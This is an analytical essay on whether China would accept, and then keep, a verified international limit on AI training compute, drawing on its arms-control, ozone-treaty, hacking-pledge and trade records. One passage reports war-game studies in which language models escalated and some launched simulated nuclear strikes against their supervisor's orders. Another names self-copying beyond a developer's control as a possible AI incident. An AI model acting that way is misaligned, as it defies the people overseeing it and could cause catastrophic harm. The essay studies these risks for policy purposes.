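China gave up even less in its pledge on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use them. China Focus notes that the statement was brief and non-binding. In principle, China did give something up, since a country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic one, called Perimeter. But the Communist Party keeps nuclear weapons under very tight control,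 and letting a machine decide to launch them would weaken that control. The pledge also leaves China free to use AI to detect an attack or advise leaders how to respond. Even so, China made the pledge two years after the United States, Britain and France made a similar one in 2022. If Beijing hesitated that long over a promise that required it to give up so little, it may simply dislike restricting its options.

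China's promise in November 2026 is less clear, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an attack ordered by a general would satisfy the second version but might not satisfy the first.

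China's account of the meeting, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions neither version. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI "always under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had used the same phrase in talks with Trump in September. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It's difficult to name any weapon or plan the pledge would require China to abandon.

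China's position on autonomous weapons follows the same pattern. In 2018 it said it wanted a treaty that would ban using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not developing them. It has since distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. Under its definition, an unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the circumstances or target, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect.

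Under the usual reading of China's definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, so adding an off switch would make it acceptable. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, since it might attack their own troops. At its September 2025 military parade, China displayed autonomous combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The definition wouldn't rule out these aircraft as long as someone could call them back.

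All of these restraints forbid a particular use of AI without limiting the underlying technology. A compute cap would instead restrict a source of many future abilities before anyone knew which ones mattered. The restraints show that China is willing to renounce uses of AI that its army doesn't want, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would renounce abilities that its army might want later. They also provide little support for either the socialization reading or the instrumental reading.

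### A danger to the party

In the example so far, the winner of the race controls the AI it builds. Racing looks much worse if the winner might lose control. Suppose a race has some chance of producing a system that nobody controls, an outcome worth −100 to every country. The optimistic state, which otherwise values the race at 14, should then prefer the limit if it thinks that chance is above about 12 percent.

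Early experiments with language models give military planners some reason to worry. Fujimoto and Benz describe war games in which researchers had five models play national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These results show that a model can recommend or take an action that the people in charge never wanted. But the models in both studies are now old and the games were artificial, so we can't conclude from them what a current system would do in a real crisis.

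The risk that an AI system would disobey its commanders is especially serious for the Chinese Communist Party. The PLA belongs to the party, not the state, and since Mao the party has insisted that it commands the gun and that the gun must never command the party. A disobedient AI system would break this rule, just as a rebellious general would. Lamberth and Scharre note that rulers have sometimes restricted weapons that threatened their own power, as when popes banned the crossbow. The party could fear a technology that might escape its control even if it cared little about humanity's long-term future or other governments' approval.

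AI that stays under control, however, could strengthen the party. The PLA's requests included tools for monitoring the population and recovering deleted data. Beijing is also already trying to make AI politically obedient by requiring public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If it fears disobedient AI, its natural response is therefore to tighten control over Chinese companies, which requires neither foreign inspectors nor an agreement with Washington.

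A treaty adds protection beyond China's own regulations only if the danger comes from abroad or if competition makes caution at home too risky. If an American system could escape and damage China, Chinese regulations wouldn't help. And if Chinese leaders thought that delaying a risky model by a year could make them lose a war, they might release it despite their fears. A limit that also held back American companies would let them delay the release.

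## How China has answered proposals to limit AI

To get a limit that also held back American companies, Chinese leaders would have to propose one to Washington or accept one from it. By early December 2026 they had done neither, though they had endorsed many principles, agreed to talks and promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. How encouraging these steps are depends on what each would oblige China to do.

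### Five levels of commitment

| Level | What it asks of China | What China had said or accepted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Endorsing aims such as safe and controllable AI | The Global AI Governance Action Plan and an arms control white paper (both 2025); AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026), for use at home |
| Dialogue | Meeting and explaining its policies | Talks on AI with the United States, agreed in May and again in September 2026 |
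| Incident notification | Telling Washington when something has gone badly wrong | A channel agreed in September 2026, with no public sign yet that it works |
| Unverified pledge | Promising something that nobody checks | Human control over nuclear launches (2024) and over military decisions that use AI (2026) |
| Verified limit | Restricting training and letting others check | Nothing |

The levels are only a rough guide to how much a commitment requires of Beijing. The pledge on nuclear launches is one level above the incident channel but probably requires less. The Communist Party was never likely to let a machine launch its missiles, but an official who used the channel honestly might have to tell Washington that a Chinese company had lost control of a model.

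### Principles and a new organization

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its safety proposals include testing AI systems for risks, grading them by how dangerous they are and sharing information about threats. But the plan also urges countries to build more data centres and computing power, and to help developing countries do the same. That makes it an unlikely first step toward a compute cap, though hardly any government was considering one at the time.

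Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, mainly to spread access to AI and coordinate rules. Asia Times reported that at the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones. Chinese state media and commentators presented these partnerships as a reason a worried Washington wanted to talk about AI.

China's November 2025 arms control white paper covers AI alongside outer space and cyberspace. In it, the government asks states to be prudent about military AI, keep weapons under human control and not use the technology to seek absolute military superiority. The paper sets no limit on training or computing power. Beijing seems to treat military AI as an arms control issue and civilian AI as a development issue. A compute cap would fit poorly with this division because it would cover both.

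China has also signed broader statements. In 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement while the United States and Britain refused. China's recent record of endorsing principles is arguably better than America's, but none of these texts obliged China to stop or delay anything.

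### The scientists who want red lines

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone much further than their government. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University.

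The group also asked governments to register training runs above a certain size. Developers would register only with their own governments, but those governments would then have the information they needed to notify others. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang signed a stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.

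These signatures suggest that a prominent scientist in China can publicly support a limit without much risk, which would be surprising if the leadership considered the idea hostile. But they are weak evidence that the leadership agrees. The arms control specialists in Johnston's account worked inside the ministries, whereas famous professors can bring an idea to officials but can't make a ministry defend it against the army or the planning agency.

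### "Fear-mongering"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman quickly agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

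On 15 September a journalist asked Guo about the same calls and about how China assessed the risks of AI. Guo was much milder this time, saying that China took those risks seriously and that the speed of AI development made it important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Guo added that no single country or company could find the answers and that the United Nations should be the main forum. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported these remarks. Guo did not accept or reject a slowdown on either day.

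China's sharp first reply may have been aimed more at Amodei's view of China than at the proposed slowdown. Lim (2026) points out in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Amodei's essay had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim thinks Beijing wants to take part as an equal when countries set AI standards. A Chinese spokesman could not easily welcome a proposal that treated China as the danger, whatever officials thought of slowing down.

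Chinese commentators went further. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop aimed to contain China. Two days earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) had reported in the same newspaper that Chinese experts thought even the winner of an AI race would not escape its dangers. These positions are compatible, since a Chinese official could believe that AI is dangerous and still suspect that an American plan to slow it down is meant to contain China.

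Guo also used the second reply to promote AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released on 14 September. Guo described it as an updated classification of AI risks, with recommendations for technical countermeasures and governance. The first version dates from September 2024 and already included the risk that people could lose control of AI. These frameworks guide companies and regulators but aren't legally binding. They also don't commit China to anything internationally, so the new version belongs with the principles, even though it may influence what Chinese companies do.

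### One agreement, two texts

The process that led to the September agreement began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The dialogue would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Biden administration held one round in Geneva in May 2024.

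China did not say at first whether it would accept an American proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side excluded chip export controls from the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen that issue. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the talks as candid and constructive.

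Six days later, each government had published its own version of the agreement. The American version appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passages on AI are nearly identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
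| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but China kept "AI" in its own text. Beijing said it "respects" the American choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference matters little for now, but it would matter in a treaty, because a rule about superintelligence in the usual sense might cover no existing system.

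A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it's unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. China's one-page statement on the whole summit gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident might involve a model breaking into a power company on its own or copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. It could also be a cyberattack by people using AI, which a government would be unlikely to report if it had ordered the attack.

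China's record with other communication channels is mixed. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. But in February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. An AI incident would be much more like the balloon shootdown, which was an embarrassing crisis for China, than the missile launch, which China had planned.

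Still, a working channel would be useful even without a limit, since it might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. On 28 September China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

### Shenzhen and the promised exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would have been modest progress, because common tests would make it easier to agree later on which models are dangerous.

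Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. It does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or progress on the incident channel. In Shenzhen, Trump objected to global AI rules because they could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

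The next day, Trump said he and Xi agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September and had just spoken against global rules, so it is unclear what he meant. He may have been referring only to the understanding about humans in military decisions, which Bessent described the same day, according to AsiaOne.

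The promised November exchange probably did not take place in the form the two governments had announced. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the South China Morning Post reported in early December that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Junior officials might have met without announcing it. If there was no meeting, that alone doesn't show which side was responsible, and a delay of a few weeks would mean little. Trump and Xi were expected to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

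Just before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who considers it the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. But Chinese officials read *Qiushi*, and foreign diplomats are not its main audience, so the article is better evidence of what the party wants its own people to think than anything Guo said to reporters.

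### "Development is paramount"

On 2 December several senior Chinese advisers discussed the American calls for a slowdown at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Faisal and Kanchwala both draw on the South China Morning Post's report of 3 December.

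Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another". The director of a large AI laboratory has an obvious interest in this view, but as a government adviser Gao probably also knows what officials want to hear.

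Gao did not oppose every restriction. He thought rules should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is fairly close to the red lines that Yao, Zhang and Xue had signed in 2024. A cap on training stops a dangerous model before anyone has built it, while Gao's rule would apply only after someone recognized that a particular system was dangerous.

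Xue Lan, who moderated the session, said the companies that build the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If Xue is right, regulators following Gao's rule might discover a violation only after training, when the model already exists and someone could steal it. Scher and colleagues based their draft treaty on compute for essentially this reason.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because regulators have to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers and have sometimes grounded whole fleets. Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting, and wanted China and the United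 States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report, neither of which the September agreement specifies.

The panellists agreed that the AI industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its successors with little human help. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow this process, but some Chinese companies are pursuing it. Jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A rule against it would therefore restrict Chinese companies more than a general promise to keep AI under control.

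### Cheap steps under two explanations

On the instrumental reading, this is what one would expect from a government that takes any benefit it can get without accepting constraints. Beijing endorsed principles that restrict nobody and gained standing by presenting itself as the cooperative power. It supports the United Nations as the main forum, where developing countries have most of the votes and China has many friends. It accepted an incident channel within a week, after hesitating for two years over the nuclear pledge. The quick acceptance is easier to understand if officials noticed that the channel, as written, doesn't yet require anyone to report anything.

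In the socialization reading, the same events are an early stage. China spent sixteen years in the Conference on Disarmament before it signed the test ban. At that pace, a dialogue agreed in 2026 would not be expected to produce a binding limit by December. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the September summit that its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more "durable and institutionalized".

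But the AI talks have so far lacked much of what, according to Johnston, made Geneva work. Chinese officials have mostly met with trade negotiators, who come to exchange tariffs for coal and soybeans and discuss AI along the way. If Chinese officials learn anything from these talks, it is probably to treat AI safety as another bargaining chip. Gong's plan to define incidents together would require engineers and lawyers to meet regularly, and they could become the kind of specialists who once made arms control a routine part of Chinese diplomacy.

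Social influence on China depends on what other countries want from it. In the 1990s, China could please developing countries by giving up nuclear tests. The countries that formed AI partnerships with China in Shanghai presumably want access to the technology, and at the moment they don't seem to want a limit on it. China can win their approval by sharing models and computing power, and may even lose some of that approval by supporting a cap that would leave them with weaker AI.

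Steps that require little sacrifice from China can't do much to settle which explanation is right. As a hypothetical example, suppose China would take any given step of this kind with a probability of 98 percent if the socialization reading is true and 95 percent if the instrumental reading is true. Someone who started with even odds between the two and then saw China take five such steps would move only from 50 to 54 percent in favour of socialization, treating the steps as independent. Now suppose China would accept a limit that required a significant sacrifice with a probability of 40 percent on the socialization reading and 10 percent on the instrumental one. If China accepted that limit, someone starting from even odds would move from 50 to 80 percent.

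China has not had to decide whether to accept a verified cap on AI, because Washington has never offered one. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its lead over China. Guo and the Hong Kong panellists were therefore responding to the heads of American companies, not to an offer from the American government. Amodei's proposal would also have kept the chip export controls, so even a flat refusal from China wouldn't show how it would respond to a cap offered with looser controls.

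American opposition also makes it easy for Xi to call for cooperation, because there is little risk that Trump will respond by proposing a treaty with inspections. China hasn't proposed a limit of its own either. In 1982 it told the superpowers on what terms it would stop making nuclear weapons, but it has made no comparable public offer on AI. Beijing may not want a cap, or it may see no point in proposing one that Trump would reject.

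## Whether China would sign and then cheat

Many Americans who oppose an AI treaty expect China to sign it, let it slow American companies and secretly break it. If they are right, a Chinese signature would be worse for the United States than a refusal. China's weapons treaties don't settle whether it would cheat, because most of them cost its civilian economy very little. Its agreements that restrained factories, exporters and industrial spies are more like a compute cap, and its record of keeping them is mixed.

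### Four premises

Dodge and Hochberg, critics of AI arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, argue most bluntly that China would sign and then cheat. Their argument needs all four of its premises to be true: Beijing wants an agreement that binds the United States, it could break the rules undetected, it would choose to break them, and it knows American law would make American companies comply.

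The evidence that Beijing wants such an agreement is thin. Dodge and Hochberg point to China's action plan for AI governance and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as a way to spread technology to China and its allies while delaying the leading country with rules. But neither proposes a limit on training, and the action plan calls for more computing power. If Beijing hoped to trap Washington in a treaty, one would expect it to have offered one by now, or at least to have welcomed the American calls for a slowdown. (Whether slowing everyone would even help China depends on where the cap is set.)

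The claim that China could cheat undetected is stronger. Dodge and Hochberg note that one model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, with no change an inspector could count. That is a good objection to a treaty on how states use AI, but a cap on training applies whatever the model is for. China could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP with a shipping container of chips, but breaking a cap of 10^26 within a year would take a building that satellites can usually find.

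Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to control chips, rented computing and even chips "already in the wild", though they admit that current enforcement is leaky. Much of this would require the same tracking that they consider hopeless in a treaty. But a treaty would also have to establish what the chips compute, while export controls only have to establish who has them.

As evidence that China would choose to cheat, they cite Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union, and China's conduct under trade agreements. Better inspections would not have helped in the German case, because other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to punish it. Their one concrete example from China's trade record is an essay about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. They conclude that China will join an AI agreement only if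 it expects an advantage. That may be true, but a government that joins out of self-interest can also comply for the same reason, as long as it would lose more by getting caught than it would gain by cheating.

American courts enforce treaties less than the last premise assumes. The United States had promised in a treaty to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court decided that Texas didn't have to obey one because Congress had never turned the promise into domestic law. Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law. When Congress put the chemical weapons treaty into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

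The United States would still find it harder than China to cheat secretly, though probably more because of leaks than because of courts. An American company that secretly broke a cap would have to keep its engineers from talking to journalists, members of Congress and rival companies eager to report it. A Chinese company would face much less risk of such leaks.

### Talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street published a week before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, recommends that Washington talk to China but sign nothing. It bases this on two failures of arms control. Japan left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, after its former partners had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built one of the largest germ warfare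 programs in history.

Open withdrawal and secret cheating call for different remedies. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, so its rivals knew what was coming. Shipyards take years to recover from limits on shipbuilding, but a company that had obeyed a cap on the size of training runs would still own its chips and could begin a larger run within weeks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, has never had inspectors. The Soviet program is therefore a strong argument against signing an AI treaty that nobody can verify, but a weaker one against a treaty with inspections.

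R Street responds that a compliant AI program would look just like a cheating one, which is roughly true for a low cap but exaggerated for a high one. It also worries that the negotiators lack technical expertise. Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to its AI talks with the Biden administration, and the Treasury now leads the American side. R Street warns that finance officials might agree to a poorly designed limit because it would look like an achievement at a summit. The warning is sensible, but it could equally be a reason to include engineers in the talks.

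Refusing to sign anything is also risky. A hotline might keep an accident from becoming a war, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country. R Street's advice makes sense for people who think the United States will win the race and that winning will be safe. Anyone who doubts either has to weigh the risk of Chinese cheating against the risk of having no limit.

### What counts as cheating

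Governments can break a limit in several ways, and the best response depends on which one it is.

| Kind of breach | What it might look like under a compute cap | What other governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the center | The army trains a forbidden model in a secret data centre | Look for hidden chips and threaten to resume training themselves |
| Tolerated locally | A city helps a favorite company hide chips, and Beijing doesn't look very hard | Give Beijing the evidence and press it to act |
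| Legalistic evasion | A developer divides one large run into several and reports each as a separate model | Write tighter definitions and settle disputes quickly |
| Open withdrawal | China gives notice and starts a larger run | Keep enough chips ready to do the same |

The sign-and-cheat argument is about violations ordered by the central government. China's missile exports were closer to legalistic evasion, at least when it reinterpreted its pledges to allow more sales. If China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, Beijing almost certainly ordered it. Neither case shows much about how the government behaves when its own companies break an international rule to save money.

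### The foam factories

The best case of that kind involves CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used to make the bubbles in insulating foam. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, ended production of the gas worldwide by 2010. China had a lot to give up under the treaty. Its government says it has phased out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances, about half the total for all developing countries.

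Without new production, the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster after 2010, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. According to NOAA (2021), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, two networks measured the gas at 13 remote sites. Scientists know roughly how long CFC-11 survives in the air, so they could use these readings to calculate how much the world was emitting. To find the source, they identified when polluted air reached two stations in eastern Asia and used wind data to trace it back. The increase in China's emissions came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

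| CFC-11 emissions, thousand metric tons a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years (from 2014) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 | 15 | 5 |

The global figures could be off by about 10,000 tons either way, so the exact size of the breach is uncertain. Eastern China seems to account for a little over half of the rise. Nobody has located the rest, because too few stations cover other parts of the world.

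Scientists published the global finding in May 2018, about five years after the decline had slowed. Journalists and campaigners reached the factories within a few more weeks. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces used the gas, and executives described this as common in the industry. By late June, investigations by the EIA and the New York Times pointed to eight factories in China as a main source, according to UN Environment (2018).

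At least some local officials seem to have helped. According to the trade publication Cooling Post, a company representative said contacts in the local environment office would phone before an inspection and tell him to shut down the factory. The workers would then hide until the inspectors had gone.

Beijing responded quickly but never accepted how large the problem was. In UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the Chinese government says it inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. Officials found one illegal plant behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and two more in unused buildings at other factories in Henan. Yet Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, reported that a center under the environment ministry still called significant use of CFC-11 in China "impossible" in May 2019.

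The inspections found far too little CFC-11 to explain the measured rise in emissions. Officials seized about 43 tons at the two Henan plants, while eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tons a year. Either inspectors missed most of the producers, or most had already stopped. NOAA's evidence gives some support to the second explanation, since production in eastern China appears to have fallen during 2017 and 2018, partly before it was exposed. According to Dialogue Earth, the environment ministry had also stressed its strict controls on these chemicals in January 2018, so Beijing may have suspected a problem before foreign scientists announced it.

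Part of the rise may not have come from illegal production. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) models how old foam releases its gas as people demolish buildings and scrap refrigerators. Under its most generous assumptions, old products could have emitted 56,000 tons a year worldwide between 2014 and 2018, compared with the roughly 69,000 tons implied by air measurements. But old foam can't explain the hidden factories, and it can't easily explain why emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, rose and fell in eastern China at about the same time as CFC-11 emissions.

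The control of this raw material is probably the crackdown's most useful lesson for an AI treaty. Only 16 plants in China produced it, as a by-product. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept supervisors at all of them every day, in two-week shifts, and ordered the producers to install meters. Watching 16 plants is far easier than searching every foam workshop in China, just as following AI chips from a few factories would be easier than inspecting every computer. Penalties were weak by comparison. The ministry fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan in 2018, an average of about 233,000 each, while producers of a related chemical were offering informers up to 500,000.

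The improvement seems to have lasted. Factories that make CFC-11 usually also produce a related gas, CFC-12. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, used 6,814 measurements from three Chinese stations to estimate that China's CFC-12 emissions fell by 72 percent between 2016 and 2024, by which time foreign press interest in the foam factories had long since faded.

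China's record is less encouraging on HFC-23, another gas under the same treaty. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. Factories can't sell much of it, so destroying it mostly just costs them money. China reported that from 2018 it was preventing 99.8 percent of these emissions. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that eastern China emitted about 5,100 tons a year from 2021 to 2023, almost as much as in 2015. In 2021, the measured emissions exceeded the total China reported for the entire country by about 3,500 tons.

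Adam and colleagues can't rule out undercounted sources, and eastern China explains only about a third of the worldwide gap. Still, the most likely explanation is that some factories destroy much less of the gas than they claim. Nobody has shown whether Beijing knows this. If it does, it has tolerated the problem for longer than it tolerated the CFC-11 factories after they were exposed.

Nothing in the CFC-11 evidence suggests that Beijing ordered the cheating. Companies appear to have broken the rules while local officials tolerated it, and the central government acted once the embarrassment became international. Social influence explains the speed of that reaction well, but so does the instrumental reading, because the national economy gained almost nothing from slightly cheaper foam. The long decline of CFC-12 slightly favors socialization, since the ministry apparently kept up its controls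 when fewer people were watching, but the HFC-23 case weakens that point.

Under a compute cap, a central government that wanted to comply could find and punish offenders in a similar way. But it would have much less reason to if the offender were one of China's best AI companies instead of a foam workshop. Other countries would also lack the kind of evidence that embarrassed Beijing, because a forbidden training run doesn't release a banned gas that can be detected in the air over South Korea.

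### The hacking pledge

The Chinese state gained more from commercial hacking than from cheap foam. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The pledge still allowed ordinary spying. It had no inspectors and no agreed way to decide whether a secret was stolen for the army or for a company.

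China's promise seemed to work at first. In June 2016, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* reported that China appeared to be keeping it, and that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years. The data came from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. According to Lawfare, FireEye's count of active intrusions fell from 60 to 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than 10 a month from autumn 2015 onward.

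The timing makes it hard to give the pledge much of the credit. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. In May 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese officers with stealing commercial secrets, its first such charges against employees of a foreign government. Obama authorized sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and in the weeks before Xi's visit that September, news outlets reported that his administration had begun preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals.

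Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was bringing the army's scattered cyber units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officers who used state resources for private profit. FireEye thinks these reforms, public exposure and American pressure all contributed. Some of the apparent decline may also reflect better concealment, since the company could count only the intrusions it found, mostly on its customers' networks. Even so, it saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge.

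American officials took about two years to make new public accusations. In November 2017, prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking companies including Siemens, in a campaign that had continued until that May. The charges did not name the Chinese government as the sponsor. A year later, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two men who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies and their customers. China denied the accusation.

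The tariff war of 2018 may have removed some of Beijing's remaining reasons for restraint, but it can't explain all of the hacking. According to the December charges, one of the campaigns began around 2014 and continued through the pledge. China seems to have reduced crude, easily detected theft by the army while more skilled hackers linked to the security ministry continued.

If the American charges are right, China's central government directed at least part of this breach. The legal wording also left plenty of room for evasion, because a stolen engine design can help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer. Dodge and Hochberg cite a newer campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about thirty targets, and succeeded against roughly four. The targets included technology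 and chemical companies, but that alone doesn't show the hackers wanted trade secrets to give to competitors.

The hacking episode supports the instrumental reading. Hacking fell when Washington made it riskier and Xi wanted more control, but it continued where the hackers could hide it or defend it as ordinary spying. China would probably treat an AI pledge without inspections the same way. A verified cap might work better because inspectors can count chips, unlike stolen secrets, but the hacking case is a good reason not to rely on a promise alone.

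### Winning the case and losing the market

China's trade commitments cover much more of its economy than the ozone treaty or the hacking pledge. After joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, China cut its average tariff from 15.3 percent to 9.8 percent by 2010 and opened many industries to foreign competitors. WTO members can bring complaints to a panel, which decides whether a government has broken the rules. If the loser doesn't change its policy, the winner may eventually impose retaliatory tariffs.

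When China loses a case at the World Trade Organization, it usually changes the specific measure the panel ruled against. In 2005, for example, it began taxing many imported car parts at the higher tariff rate for whole vehicles. The United States, the European Union and Canada complained and won, and China dropped the rule in September 2009. China also limited exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. After a complaint in March 2012, it lost that case too, and it ended its export quotas in January 2015.

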